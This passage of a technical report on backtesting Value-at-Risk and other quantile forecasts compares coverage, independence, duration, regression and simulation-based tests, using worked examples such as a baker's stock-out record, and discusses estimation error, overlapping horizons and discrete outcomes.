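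Using too many levels can make a test reject valid forecasts too often. With 64 levels and 250 days, Pearson's test rejected 21.5% of valid forecasts, because most ranges had an expected count far below one. Nass's correction reduced this to 4.8%. Kratz and colleagues recommend using at least four levels and consider Nass's test a good compromise between reliable size and power. The likelihood-ratio test has more power, partly because its two parameters match the kind of fault in these simulations. It could miss a fault that is poorly described by a shift or stretch of the normal distribution.

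Gordy and McNeil let the tester decide how much each level matters. Each day gets a score, the total weight of all the levels at which there was a hit:

$$S_t=\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k I_{t,k} .$$

The expected score is $\sum_k w_k\alpha_k$, and the covariances between levels give its standard deviation $\sigma$. The test statistic is

$$Z=\frac{\sqrt T\left(\bar S-\sum_k w_k\alpha_k\right)}{\sigma},$$

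where $\bar S$ is the average score, and the tester compares it with the normal distribution. Putting all the weight on one level gives the standardised hit count. The weights can also spread smoothly over a whole range of levels, if the tester knows the forecast probability of each outcome. Since 2013, US banks have had to report this probability for every trading day, so their supervisors can reconstruct the hits at any level.

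A weighted score is powerful when the errors at different levels have the same sign. With equal weights, the forecaster's three counts add up to 619 hits against an expected 560, with a standard deviation of 19.7. This gives $Z$ = 3.00 and a p-value of 0.3%, so at $\gamma$ = 1% the forecasts fail the combined test even though they pass at each level separately.

Errors of opposite sign at different levels cancel in the equally weighted score. If a forecaster assumes a normal distribution but losses follow a t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same variance, hits occur on about 1.5% of days for the 1% forecast and about 4.4% for the 5% forecast. Gordy and McNeil simulated this case with 750 days and the levels 0.5%, 1% and 5%. At $\gamma$ = 5%, the equally weighted score rejected 10.7% of the time, less often than a test of the 1% level alone, which rejected 33.9% of the time.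 Pearson's test on the same three levels, in which errors do not cancel, rejected 55.5% of the time.

They nevertheless advise against choosing weights for power alone. Common VaR models tend to be most wrong in the extreme tail, so the most powerful weights would concentrate there, and one or two very large losses could then decide the result. They prefer weights that reflect what the forecast user cares about.

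### What to report for each level

The same forecaster's record has now passed at every quantile level, failed at every level, narrowly passed one joint test and clearly failed another. As with the choice between Christoffersen's joint and separate tests, the tester should therefore fix $\gamma$, the quantile levels, the test and any correction for multiple testing before looking at the outcomes. A tester who needs to know which levels to trust should use separate tests with Holm's correction, and one who needs a verdict on the whole set of forecasts should use a joint test.

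The results should include enough detail for readers to apply a different standard. For each level, that means the number of days, the hit count, the p-value and a confidence interval for the hit probability. The interval contains every hit probability that Kupiec's test would not reject, at $\gamma$ = 5% for a 95% interval and at $\gamma$ = 1% for a 99% interval. For the 1,000-day record it looks like this:

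| Quantile level | Hits (expected) | p-value | 95% interval | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 (10) | 2.2% | 1.1% to 2.8% | 0.9% to 3.1% |
| 5% | 66 (50) | 2.7% | 5.2% to 8.3% | 4.8% to 8.8% |
| 50% | 535 (500) | 2.7% | 50.4% to 56.6% | 49.4% to 57.5% |

A level passes if its interval contains $\alpha$, so the table shows which levels pass at each significance level. A pass can be weak evidence of correct coverage. At $\gamma$ = 1%, the 1% forecast passes, but its true hit probability could be three times the nominal 1%.

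## Since 2003: patterns of dependence that Christoffersen's test misses

Christoffersen's test compares the hit rate on days after a hit with the rate on other days. It uses nothing older than yesterday's result, so hits can depend strongly on one another and still pass. Take a baker who opens five days a week, from Tuesday to Saturday, and accepts running out on 20% of days. Ten weeks, with one group of digits per week, might give this record:

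10000 11000 11000 00000 00000 00010 00010 00010 00010 00010

The ten hits in 50 days exactly match the intended rate of 20%. But the baker ran out on each of the first three Tuesdays, and later on five Fridays in a row.

| Compared with | Hit rate after a hit | Hit rate after a non-hit | LR statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous day | 2 of 10 (20%) | 7 of 39 (18%) | 0.02 |
| The same weekday a week earlier | 7 of 9 (78%) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 20.1 |

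The first row is Christoffersen's independence test, and the second uses the same formula with a gap of five days. The critical value at $\gamma$ = 5% is 3.84 in both rows. If the hits on each weekday depend only on earlier hits on that weekday, hits on neighbouring days are independent, so $LR_{ind}$ cannot detect the dependence however long the series is.

### Volatility that follows the clock

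The same problem arises in financial markets within a single day. *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data* (Clements and Taylor, 2003) shows that Christoffersen's approach is inappropriate for intraday returns on FTSE 100 index futures, whose volatility rises and falls on a regular schedule during the trading day.

Suppose a trading day is divided into 16 half-hours, and an interval forecast misses 35% of the time in the first half-hour and 3% of the time in each of the others. The average miss rate is 5%, as intended. The probability of a miss is 4.2% if the previous half-hour was a miss and 5.0% otherwise, so comparing consecutive half-hours barely reveals the fault. But the probability is 17% if the same half-hour on the previous day was a miss and 4.4% otherwise.

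Clements and Taylor proposed two remedies, a regression of the hits on time-of-day indicators and a Markov test that compares each period with the one a full cycle earlier. They applied these methods to forecasts from standard volatility models, with and without a daily cycle, and the methods led to different conclusions.

### Regression on past hits and the forecast

A tester who doesn't know the right gap in advance can check several at once. Engle and Manganelli (2004), in *CAViaR*, proposed the dynamic quantile (DQ) test. The tester subtracts $\alpha$ from each hit indicator and regresses the result on a constant, the last $k$ centred hits and the forecast itself:

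$$I_t-\alpha=\beta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\,(I_{t-i}-\alpha)+\beta_{k+1}\,q_t+u_t .$$

If the forecasts are valid, nothing known in advance helps to predict $I_t-\alpha$, so every coefficient is zero. The constant checks the frequency of hits and the lagged terms check for clustering. The last term checks whether hits are more common when the forecast is high or when it is low. A baker who cuts back too far after a slow week, for example, would run out mostly on days with low forecasts. The test statistic is

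$$DQ=\frac{\hat\beta' X'X\hat\beta}{\alpha(1-\alpha)},$$

where each row of $X$ holds one day's explanatory variables. The numerator is the sum of the squared fitted values, which is large when the regression predicts hits well. The denominator is the variance of a valid hit indicator. In long series the tester compares DQ with a chi-squared distribution with $k+2$ degrees of freedom, one for each coefficient.

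*Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* uses four lags and calls this the standard specification. Four lags would leave out the lag that matters for the baker.

### Waiting times between hits

Christoffersen and Pelletier (2004), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk: A Duration-Based Approach*, tested the waiting times between hits instead. If hits are independent with probability $\alpha$, the chance of a hit tomorrow doesn't depend on how long ago the last one was. Clustering produces too many short waits and too many very long ones.

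For independent hits, the waiting time $D$ approximately follows an exponential distribution with density $\alpha e^{-\alpha D}$. The free model is a Weibull distribution, which has one more parameter:

$$f(D)=a^b\,b\,D^{\,b-1}e^{-(aD)^b} .$$

At $b=1$, the Weibull distribution is exponential with rate $a$. The chance of a hit $D$ days after the last one, given none in between, is proportional to $D^{\,b-1}$. When $b$ is below one, this chance falls over time, so hits cluster. With $b=0.5$, it is four times as high one day after a hit as it is 16 days after. A likelihood-ratio test of $b=1$ checks whether hits are independent, and adding the restriction $a=\alpha$ also checks their frequency.

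The test needs a fair number of hits. A year of daily 1% forecasts typically has two or three, which gives only one or two complete waiting times between hits.

Under the Weibull curve, the chance of a hit can rise or fall with time since the last one, but it can't peak at a particular gap. The baker's waiting times average 5.3 days with a standard deviation of 4.4, close to the 5 and 4.5 expected from independent hits at 20%. The duration test would therefore find almost nothing wrong with this record, even though five of the nine waits last exactly five days.

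### One condition behind all the tests

Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier (2011), in *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data*, brought these tests into a single framework. If forecasts are valid, the centred hits form a martingale difference sequence, which means that their expected value is always zero given the information available beforehand. Now take any quantity $g_{t-1}$ that the tester knows in advance. Then

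$$\mathrm E\big[(I_t-\alpha)\,g_{t-1}\big]=\mathrm E\big[g_{t-1}\,\mathrm E(I_t-\alpha\mid\mathcal F_{t-1})\big]=0 ,$$

so every choice of $g_{t-1}$ gives a possible test. Choosing yesterday's centred hit tests for the dependence that Christoffersen had in mind. Choosing the forecast gives the last term of the DQ regression.

Choosing the centred hits from each of the last $k$ days leads to the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for autocorrelation:

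$$LB=T(T+2)\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{r_i^2}{T-i},$$

where $r_i$ is the correlation between centred hits $i$ days apart. For the baker's record, $LB$ is 5.5 with four lags, well below the critical value of 9.49 at $\gamma$ = 5%. A fifth lag raises it to 29.9, far above the new critical value of 11.07. The framework makes the tester's problem clear: there are endless choices of $g_{t-1}$, and each test covers only a few.

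### Moment conditions

The generalised method of moments (GMM) combines several of these zero-expectation conditions in one statistic. Candelon, Colletaz, Hurlin and colleagues (2011) applied it to waiting times, in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk: A GMM Duration-Based Test*. Their first condition uses the standardised waiting time,

$$M_1(d)=\frac{1-\alpha d}{\sqrt{1-\alpha}},$$

and later ones use higher powers of $d$. For independent hits with probability $\alpha$, these polynomials have mean zero and variance one and are uncorrelated with each other. With $n$ waiting times, the joint statistic is therefore a plain sum of squares,

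$$J=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}M_j(d_i)\right)^2 ,$$

which the tester compares with a chi-squared distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom. There is no Weibull curve to fit, and the tester doesn't have to specify what bad forecasts look like.

Dumitrescu and colleagues used the same method on hit counts. They cut the series into blocks of $N$ days and check whether the number of hits in a block, $y$, follows the binomial distribution. Their first condition concerns the average count. The second can be rearranged to show which kinds of dependence it detects:

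$$P_2(y)=\frac{(y-N\alpha)^2-(1-2\alpha)(y-N\alpha)-N\alpha(1-\alpha)}{\alpha(1-\alpha)\sqrt{2N(N-1)}}
=\frac{2\sum_{s<t}(I_s-\alpha)(I_t-\alpha)}{\alpha(1-\alpha)\sqrt{2N(N-1)}} .$$

The sum on the right runs over all pairs of days in the block. With $N=2$, the only pair is two neighbouring days, and Dumitrescu and colleagues note that the test is then close to Christoffersen's joint test. Larger blocks add pairs that are further apart. In their simulations with blocks of 100 days, the test rejected valid forecasts at close to the intended 5% rate, even for $\alpha$ = 1%.

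Because all pairs have equal weight, many pairs with no dependence can mask a strong dependence at one gap. Pairs that straddle two blocks do not count. If the baker uses blocks of one week, every pair of consecutive Fridays falls in different blocks.

### Simulation instead of the chi-squared distribution

Ziggel, Berens and colleagues (2013), in *A New Set of Improved Value-at-Risk Backtests*, pointed out that hits can bunch together without depending on each other. If a model's hit probability is 0.5% throughout a calm year and 1.5% throughout a turbulent one, most hits will fall in the second year, even if each day's result is independent within each year. They therefore test whether the hit probability is constant as well as whether hits are independent. Their statistic uses the dates $t_1,\dots,t_m$ of the $m$ hits:

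$$S=t_1^2+(T-t_m)^2+\sum_{i=2}^{m}(t_i-t_{i-1})^2+\varepsilon .$$

The last term, $\varepsilon$, is a tiny random number that breaks ties. The sum of squares is smallest when hits are evenly spaced and grows when they bunch. An unusually small value shows that hits are too regular. For a joint test, the user can choose how much weight to give the frequency of hits relative to their spacing.

The statistic also depends on where a cluster lies. The clustered 25-day series from the first section, with its five hits in a row near the middle, gives $S$ = 225, while five hits placed at random would give 167 on average. If the same run came in the first five days, $S$ would be 405. This dependence suits a test of whether the hit probability changed during the period, but it means the test can miss a short burst in the middle of the record.

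Ziggel and colleagues find the critical value of $S$ by simulation instead of using a chi-squared approximation. If hits are independent with a constant probability, all arrangements of $m$ hits over $T$ days are equally likely, so a program can place $m$ hits at random many thousands of times and calculate $S$ each time. The critical value for bunching at $\gamma$ = 5% is the value that only 5% of the simulated statistics exceed.

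The same method, known as Monte Carlo testing, works for any statistic in this report that uses only the hits. For a test that includes the frequency, the program draws each day as a hit with probability $\alpha$. If $M$ simulated series produce $B$ statistics at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{B+1}{M+1} .$$

The observed series counts as one of the $M+1$ because, if the forecasts are valid, it comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones. The calculation doesn't use a long-series approximation, so the p-value is reliable even with three hits.

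Ties still need attention because hits come in whole numbers. With random tie-breaking, the false-alarm rate equals $\gamma$ exactly, but a random number then decides some of the results. In a one-sided frequency test with $\alpha$ = 1%, 250 days and $\gamma$ = 5%, six or more hits have a probability of 4.1% and always lead to rejection. To reach 5%, the test must also reject about 13% of the records with exactly five hits, so two banks with five hits each could get different verdicts. Random tie-breaking is useful for comparing tests in a simulation study, but a supervisor would do better to leave it out and accept a slightly lower false-alarm rate.

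### Looking back a week or a month

Pajhede extended Christoffersen's Markov chain so that the probability of a hit can depend on the previous $k$ days. Giving every possible history its own hit probability requires $2^k$ probabilities, or 1,024 for $k=10$, so he proposed two simpler versions.

The generalised Markov test has only two hit probabilities, $p_E$ if there was at least one hit in the last $k$ days and $p_S$ if there was none. The tester sorts days by this criterion instead of by yesterday's result and uses Christoffersen's formulas unchanged. The degrees of freedom also stay the same, one for independence and two for the joint test. Pajhede suggests setting $k$ to 5, 10 or 20, which is a week, two weeks or a month of trading. A small $k$ can miss longer dependence, while a large one uses up more observations at the start of the series.

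The Markov duration test has a separate hit probability for each number of days since the last hit, up to $k$, and one more for longer waits. Unlike the Weibull curve, these probabilities can follow any pattern. There are $k+1$ of them, so the independence test should have $k$ degrees of freedom and the joint test $k+1$. (Pajhede's theorem gives one fewer in each case. His own proof for the joint test arrives at $k+1$, and for $k=1$ only the higher numbers agree with Christoffersen's test.)

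On the baker's record with $k=5$, the two versions disagree. The generalised Markov test finds hits on 8 of 33 days that follow a hit within the last five days, and on 1 of 12 other days. Its independence statistic is 1.6, which is not enough to reject. The Markov duration test finds these hit rates:

| Days since the last hit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | More than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits / days | 2/9 | 0/6 | 0/6 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/12 |

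Its statistic is 17.8, above the critical value of 11.07 for five degrees of freedom at $\gamma$ = 5%. The chi-squared p-value of 0.3% is only a rough approximation with 45 usable days, but the rate of five in six after five days points to dependence at a five-day lag.

### Comparing the tests fairly

A test that rejects more bad forecasts than another may simply reject more forecasts of every kind. Pajhede measured this effect by simulating 100,000 valid hit series for each case and using chi-squared critical values at $\gamma$ = 5%. The table shows how often four joint tests rejected these valid series.

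| | $\alpha$ = 1%, 500 days | $\alpha$ = 1%, 1,500 days | $\alpha$ = 5%, 500 days | $\alpha$ = 5%, 1,500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christoffersen's joint test | 1.1% | 3.1% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| Generalised Markov, $k$ = 10 | 2.7% | 4.2% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Markov duration, $k$ = 10 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| Markov duration, $k$ = 20 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 3.4% | 9.6% |

The Markov duration test with $k$ = 20 almost never rejects valid 1% forecasts, but over 1,500 days it rejects valid 5% forecasts nearly twice as often as intended. These critical values would therefore understate the test's power for the 1% forecasts and overstate it for the 5% forecasts. Simulated critical values give every test the same false-alarm rate, so any remaining difference in rejection rates is a difference in power.

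After this correction, Pajhede compared the tests on 1% forecasts whose hit probability rises to 3% for five days after each hit. With 1,000 days, no test detected the fault even half the time. This is unsurprising because such a series has about 11 hits, and only one or two of them are followed by another within five days. Rejection rates were markedly higher when the hit probability rose to 4%. In each case, the best test was one whose free model matched how the hits were generated.

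He also tested VaR forecasts from historical simulation, which uses the last 250 or 500 returns and so adapts slowly. Pajhede cites a 2010 study by Pérignon and Smith in which 73% of the banks that disclosed their VaR method used historical simulation. He simulated returns with changing volatility, based on estimates for the S&P 500. With 1,000 days and $\gamma$ = 5%, both of his tests with $k$ = 10 rejected about twice as often as Christoffersen's joint test, for both 1% and 5% VaR. The Markov duration test did slightly better than the generalised Markov test for 1% VaR, but could do much worse for 5% VaR.

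When forecasts adapt too slowly to changes in volatility, pooling all hits from the last ten days helps a test detect the fault, because high volatility lasts for weeks. But pooling hides the pattern in the baker's hits, which depend on one particular gap, and no test is best against both faults.

### A disagreement between tests in 2026

*Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns*, the June 2026 study, provides a recent case in which the DQ test and Christoffersen's joint test disagree. Its models assume that the market moves between hidden regimes, each with its own distribution of returns, and calculate VaR from the probability of being in each regime the next day. The study tested these forecasts on 572 days of returns from January 2024 to April 2026. It also included two other methods: a filtered bootstrap, which resamples past returns, and CAViaR, Engle and Manganelli's own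 model, which forecasts the quantile directly. The results for 1% VaR were:

| Model | Hits (5.7 expected) | Joint test, p-value | DQ test, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 regimes | 9 | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| 18 regimes | 9 | 13.7% | 1.7% |
| Filtered bootstrap | 8 | 16% | 4% |
| CAViaR | 6 | 14% | 1% |

At $\gamma$ = 5%, all four models pass the joint test, but only the three-regime model passes the DQ test. For 5% VaR, all four pass both tests.

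The study attributes the disagreement to the joint test's low power. Its simulations used 5,000 hit series for each of several strengths of clustering, again with 572 days and $\gamma$ = 5%. The strength $\rho$ is the probability of a hit after a hit minus the probability of a hit after a non-hit.

| $\rho$ | Hit probability after a hit ($\alpha$ = 1%) | Power at $\alpha$ = 1% | Power at $\alpha$ = 5% |
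|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.0% | 11.4% | 15.3% |
| 0.10 | 10.9% | 22.1% | 39.0% |
| 0.20 | 20.8% | 42.6% | 83.9% |
| 0.30 | 30.7% | 62.8% | 97.9% |
| 0.50 | 50.5% | 81.5% | 100% |

The study describes $\rho$ = 0.20 as moderate clustering, although at $\alpha$ = 1% it makes a hit 26 times as likely after a hit as after a non-hit. The joint test still fails to detect this clustering more than half the time. These simulations also favour Christoffersen's test, because their hits depend only on the previous day. The test's true size here was 3.2%, so a simulated critical value would raise its power somewhat.

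A pass at $\alpha$ = 1% is therefore weak evidence for any of the four models. But this doesn't show that the DQ rejections are right. The power calculation applies only to the coverage tests, and the DQ p-values come from the chi-squared distribution, which is a poor approximation when only six hits are expected.

The published statistics let us check how much the approximation matters. Both regime models have nine hits and $LR_{ind}$ = 2.36, which corresponds to exactly one pair of hits on consecutive days. That pair contributes about 8 points to DQ. Together, the constant and the four lags account for about 11 points in each model. DQ is 12.3 for the three-regime model and 15.5 for the 18-regime model, so the forecast term must add about 1 point to the first and 4 to the second. The two models therefore differ in how their hits relate to the size of the forecast, not in any longer pattern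 of clustering.

Valid forecasts can easily produce a DQ of 15.5. About 4% of valid series of this length have five or fewer hits, two of them within four days of each other, and these all score above 18. Another 3% have six hits, two of them that close together, and score around 15 or more. A simulated p-value for the 18-regime model would therefore probably be above 5%, not 1.7%. The result is a reason to examine the model, but it does not show that DQ detected a fault that Christoffersen's test missed.

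### What the older test keeps in its favour

Christoffersen's test needs four counts and a logarithm, so anyone with the hit series can check the result by hand. The Weibull duration test needs numerical optimisation, and DQ needs the forecasts, which an outside tester may not have, as well as the hits. Fifteen years after Christoffersen's test was published, Ziggel and colleagues still described it as one of the most frequently used backtests.

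Christoffersen's test also has no settings to choose. The newer tests require a number of lags, a block size, a set of moments or a value of $k$, and this choice can decide the result, as the baker's record shows. A tester who tries several settings and reports the one with the strongest rejection will raise many false alarms. For example, if separate Markov tests are run at gaps of one to five days, each at $\gamma$ = 5%, at least one will reject valid forecasts about 23% of the time in long series.

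A rejection by Christoffersen's test is also easy to interpret. The unrestricted model consists of two hit rates, so the tester can report how much the hit rate rose after a hit. A large GMM statistic shows only that the hits don't follow the expected distribution, and the tester must look further to find out why.

These advantages justify reporting $LR_{ind}$ first, but not relying on it alone. When volatility is likely to persist, the generalised Markov test with $k$ = 10 is a natural second test because it keeps the same four counts and interpretation. When the outcome follows a known cycle, the tester should compare each result with the one a full cycle earlier, which is five days for the baker or 24 hours for hourly electricity prices. In either case, the tester should fix the settings before looking at the hits and simulate the p-value, which takes a computer seconds for a few hundred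 days of data.

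## Estimated models, overlapping horizons and repeated testing

Simulated p-values remove the error in the chi-squared approximation, but they are still correct only if valid forecasts produce independent hits with probability $\alpha$ and the tester tests the record only once. These conditions can fail even when the forecasting method is sound, because forecasters estimate their models from limited data, forecast several days ahead or deal with small counts, and testers often repeat the test every week.

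### Forecasts from estimated parameters

Suppose demand is independent from day to day, and the baker's 5% quantile forecast is the value that demand exceeded on 5% of the past 250 days. The method is sound, but the estimate is off by chance. Its true hit probability has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05\times0.95/250}$, or 1.4 percentage points, so a true rate of 3.6% or 6.4% would be nothing unusual. If the baker never updates the forecast, the same error affects every day of the backtest. With $R$ days for estimation and $T$ days for testing, the variance of the hit count is approximately

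$$T\alpha(1-\alpha)+T^2\,\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{R}=T\alpha(1-\alpha)\left(1+\frac TR\right).$$

The coverage tests account only for the first term. When $T=R$, the true variance is twice what Kupiec's test assumes, and at $\gamma$ = 5% the test rejects about 17% of the time. With ten times as many days for estimation as for testing, the rejection rate is about 6%.

Kerkhof and Melenberg (2002), in *Backtesting for Risk-Based Regulatory Capital*, listed estimation error among the serious shortcomings of the Basel hit count. Escanciano and Olmo (2010), in *Backtesting parametric value-at-risk with estimation risk*, worked out the correction for a wide class of models. They split the surplus of hits into three parts: ordinary chance, estimation error, and an error that remains if the model is wrong even at its best parameter values. If the model is right, the third part is zero, and in long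 series $\sqrt T(\hat p-\alpha)$ is normal with variance

$$\sigma^2=\alpha(1-\alpha)+2w_1A\rho+w_2AVA' .$$

Here $A$ measures how much a small change in the parameters changes the hit probability, $V$ is the variance of each observation's contribution to the parameter estimates, and $\rho$ is the covariance between that contribution and the hit on the same day. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ depend on $c=T/R$ and on how the forecaster updates the estimates. The corrected test divides the surplus of hits by an estimate of $\sigma\sqrt T$ and compares the result with the normal distribution.

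For the baker's empirical quantile, $AVA' = \alpha(1-\alpha)$ and $A\rho = -\alpha(1-\alpha)$, so the formula simplifies. The last two columns show how often Kupiec's uncorrected test rejects at $\gamma$ = 5% in long series.

| Data used for each forecast | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $\sigma^2/[\alpha(1-\alpha)]$ | $T=R$ | $T=2R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $R$ days only (fixed) | $0$ | $c$ | $1+c$ | 17% | 26% |
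| All days so far (recursive) | $1-\frac{\ln(1+c)}{c}$ | $2-\frac{2\ln(1+c)}{c}$ | $1$ | 5% | 5% |
| Latest $R$ days (rolling), $c\le1$ | $\frac c2$ | $c-\frac{c^2}{3}$ | $1-\frac{c^2}{3}$ | 1.6% | – |
| Latest $R$ days (rolling), $c>1$ | $1-\frac1{2c}$ | $1-\frac1{3c}$ | $\frac{2}{3c}$ | – | 0.07% |

Estimation error can therefore make the test reject too often or too rarely. With a fixed estimate, the error adds to the variance. With a rolling estimate, a run of hits enters the estimation window and raises later forecasts, which then produce fewer hits. With a recursive estimate, the two effects cancel exactly, but this result is specific to this simple forecast.

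Escanciano and Olmo simulated returns from a GARCH model, in which each day's volatility depends on the previous day's volatility and squared return. They estimated the parameters once and did not update them. The excess of false alarms was largest for 5% VaR. With 250 days for estimation and 500 for testing, a test at $\gamma$ = 5% would reject correct models about 14% of the time, about nine percentage points too often. The correction brought the rate much closer to 5%. For 1% VaR, the normal approximation was poor with or without the correction because there were too few hits.

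### Why historical simulation passes the frequency test

Historical simulation is the baker's rolling method applied to portfolio returns. Escanciano and Pei (2012), in *Pitfalls in backtesting Historical Simulation VaR models*, proved that the frequency test is always inconsistent against it and against a version that first adjusts past returns for volatility. This means that the test's probability of rejecting bad forecasts from either method does not approach one as the series grows. They also showed that the test's power can be below $\gamma$ even in large samples.

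The rolling case in the table helps explain this result. Because the forecast is a recent empirical quantile, the overall hit rate stays close to $\alpha$ even when the forecasts don't respond properly to changes in volatility. More data brings the hit rate closer to $\alpha$, which is why the frequency test lost power in longer series in the simulations by Dumitrescu and colleagues described earlier.

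A supervisor who sets capital requirements by counting hits has the same problem. Escanciano and Pei found that the regulatory multipliers were too low in an application to three US stocks. They proposed a backtest that uses weights chosen from the data and has good power against both versions of historical simulation. Christoffersen's independence test is a simpler remedy, since slow adaptation causes hits to cluster.

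### Testing a model or testing its forecasts

Whether to correct for estimation error depends on whether the test is meant to assess the model or the forecasts it produced. Escanciano and Olmo's null hypothesis is that the model would give the right quantile at its true, unknown parameter values. Under this hypothesis, a rejection caused by a poor estimate is a false alarm. But a bank sets aside capital according to the forecasts it issued, and if their hit probability was 6.4% instead of 5%, they were wrong even if estimation error was the only cause.

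Correcting for estimation error can change the result of a coverage test. *Backtesting Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall in the Presence of Estimation Error* (Barendse, Kole and van Dijk, 2019) tested 2.5% VaR forecasts for the FTSE 100 index from July 2007 to July 2009. For a GARCH model re-estimated on the latest 500 days, the frequency test's p-value was 2% without the correction and 12% with it. The corrected result means that the model might have been adequate and its parameter estimates unlucky. Even so, losses exceeded the VaR on at least 4.5% of days for every model tested, so anyone who relied on the forecasts had at least 1.8 times the intended number of hits.

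A model developer should therefore use the corrected test and a forecast user the uncorrected one. In simulations by Barendse and colleagues, uncorrected tests of VaR and expected shortfall rejected correct models up to 36% of the time at $\gamma$ = 5%, and corrected tests at most 15%. The correction also reduced power by up to 10 to 15 percentage points. An outside tester may be unable to apply it, since it requires the model and its estimation method as well as the hits.

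### Forecasts several days ahead

The proof that valid forecasts produce independent hits required forecasts one step ahead. Now suppose that the forecaster issues a forecast every day for an outcome $h$ days later. Let $I_t$ be the hit for the outcome at date $t$, so that validity means $\Pr(I_t=1\mid\mathcal F_{t-h})=\alpha$. The forecaster already knows $I_{t-k}$ when issuing this forecast if $k\ge h$, and then

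$$\mathrm E\big[(I_t-\alpha)(I_{t-k}-\alpha)\big]=\mathrm E\big[(I_{t-k}-\alpha)\,\mathrm E(I_t-\alpha\mid\mathcal F_{t-h})\big]=0 .$$

For $k$ from 1 to $h-1$, the earlier outcome is still unknown when the later forecast is made, so the argument fails and the two hits can be dependent.

Take a bank that forecasts its total loss over the next five days. Suppose daily losses are independent and normally distributed, and the bank knows their distribution, so its forecasts are perfect. Two totals that end one day apart have four days in common, and a large loss on any of those days raises both. For $\alpha$ = 5%, the bivariate normal distribution gives these probabilities:

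| Days since an earlier hit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days the two totals share | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of a hit | 50% | 31% | 19% | 10% | 5% |

With a year of such forecasts, $LR_{ind}$ is typically about 24, far above the critical value of 3.84, so Christoffersen's test would reject perfect forecasts almost every time. The overlap also makes the variance of the hit count 2.9 times what it would be with independent hits. As a result, Kupiec's frequency test at $\gamma$ = 5% rejects these forecasts about 25% of the time in long series.

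The simplest remedy is to split the series into five groups, putting every fifth forecast in the same group so that forecasts within a group don't overlap. Within a group, the bank knows the previous result before it issues the next forecast, so valid forecasts again produce independent hits and both coverage tests work as usual. Because the groups are related, the tester applies the Bonferroni correction, running each group's test at $\gamma/5$ and rejecting the forecasts if any group fails.

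This method wastes information. With 1,000 days split into five groups and $\alpha$ = 5%, each group has 200 forecasts and ten expected hits. For an overall $\gamma$ of 5%, each Kupiec test uses a 1% significance level, so a group passes with 4 to 18 hits. Forecasts with nearly twice the intended hit rate could pass in all five groups.

A tester can instead keep all the forecasts together and estimate the variance with the dependence included. Barendse and colleagues use this approach and combine it with their correction for estimation error. For the hit frequency alone, the variance is

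$$\sigma^2=\alpha(1-\alpha)+2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\mathrm{Cov}(I_t,I_{t-k}),$$

and the tester compares $\sqrt T(\hat p-\alpha)/\hat\sigma$ with the normal distribution. In the bank's example, 1,000 overlapping forecasts contain as much information about the hit frequency as 346 independent ones, compared with 200 in each group of the split sample. But the tester must estimate four covariances from about 50 hits, and the estimated variance can even come out negative. For rare hits, the split sample is cruder but safer.

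### Several horizons in one test

Forecasters often cover several horizons at once. A bank may issue VaR for one to ten days ahead, and separate tests for each horizon would raise the multiple-testing problem again. Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2023), in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, test all horizons and quantile levels together. For each combination, they fit a line to the conditional quantile of the outcome given the forecast:

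$$\text{quantile of } Y_t \text{ given } q_{t,h}=a_h+b_h\,q_{t,h} .$$

If the forecasts are autocalibrated, meaning they are right given their own values, $a_h=0$ and $b_h=1$ for every horizon and level. A user who sees only the forecast then has no reason to adjust it. The test measures how far all the intercepts and slopes together are from 0 and 1, respectively.

The critical values come from a block bootstrap. The tester draws blocks of consecutive days from the record with replacement, joins them into an artificial series and repeats the calculation many times. Whole blocks preserve the dependence between neighbouring days, including that created by overlapping horizons, so the tester does not need to estimate a large covariance matrix.

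Fosten and colleagues applied the test to GARCH forecasts of S&P 500 returns one to ten trading days ahead, at the 1%, 2.5% and 5% quantiles. The test rejected the forecasts as a set. The errors were larger at longer horizons and in the far tail. VaR was too low in calm periods and too high in turbulent ones. A count of hits could miss this fault, because extra hits in calm periods can offset missing hits in turbulent ones.

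### When the outcome can equal the forecast

Bread sells in large enough quantities for the coverage tests to work tolerably well, but birthday cakes may not. Suppose daily cake orders follow a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts) with a mean of one, and the baker wants the 5% quantile.

| Forecast $q$ | $\Pr(Y>q)$ | $\Pr(Y\ge q)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cakes | 8.0% | 26.4% |
| 3 cakes | 1.9% | 8.0% |
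| 4 cakes | 0.4% | 1.9% |

No whole number has a hit rate of 5%. The correct forecast is three cakes, the only one that satisfies the inequalities from the first section, $\Pr(Y>q)\le\alpha\le\Pr(Y\ge q)$. But orders exceed three on only 1.9% of days, so Kupiec's test at $\gamma$ = 5% rejects this correct forecast about 80% of the time after 250 days and almost always after 1,000. A forecast of two cakes is also rejected about 97% of the time after 1,000 days, so the baker then has no forecast likely to pass.

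The remedy is to test the inequalities separately, each with a one-sided binomial test at $\gamma/2$. The tester checks that the outcome was not above the forecast on too many days for a rate of $\alpha$, and that it was not at or above the forecast on too few. Over 1,000 days, the forecast of three cakes would typically give counts of 19 and 80. The expected count at a rate of exactly 5% is 50, so neither count is evidence against the forecast.

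If the forecaster provides the whole probability distribution, the tester can also restore the 5% rate by randomising. On days with exactly three orders, the tester uses a random draw to count a hit with probability 51%. The total hit probability is 1.9% plus 51% of 6.1%, or 5%, so the usual tests apply. As with random tie-breaking, some of the results then depend on chance.

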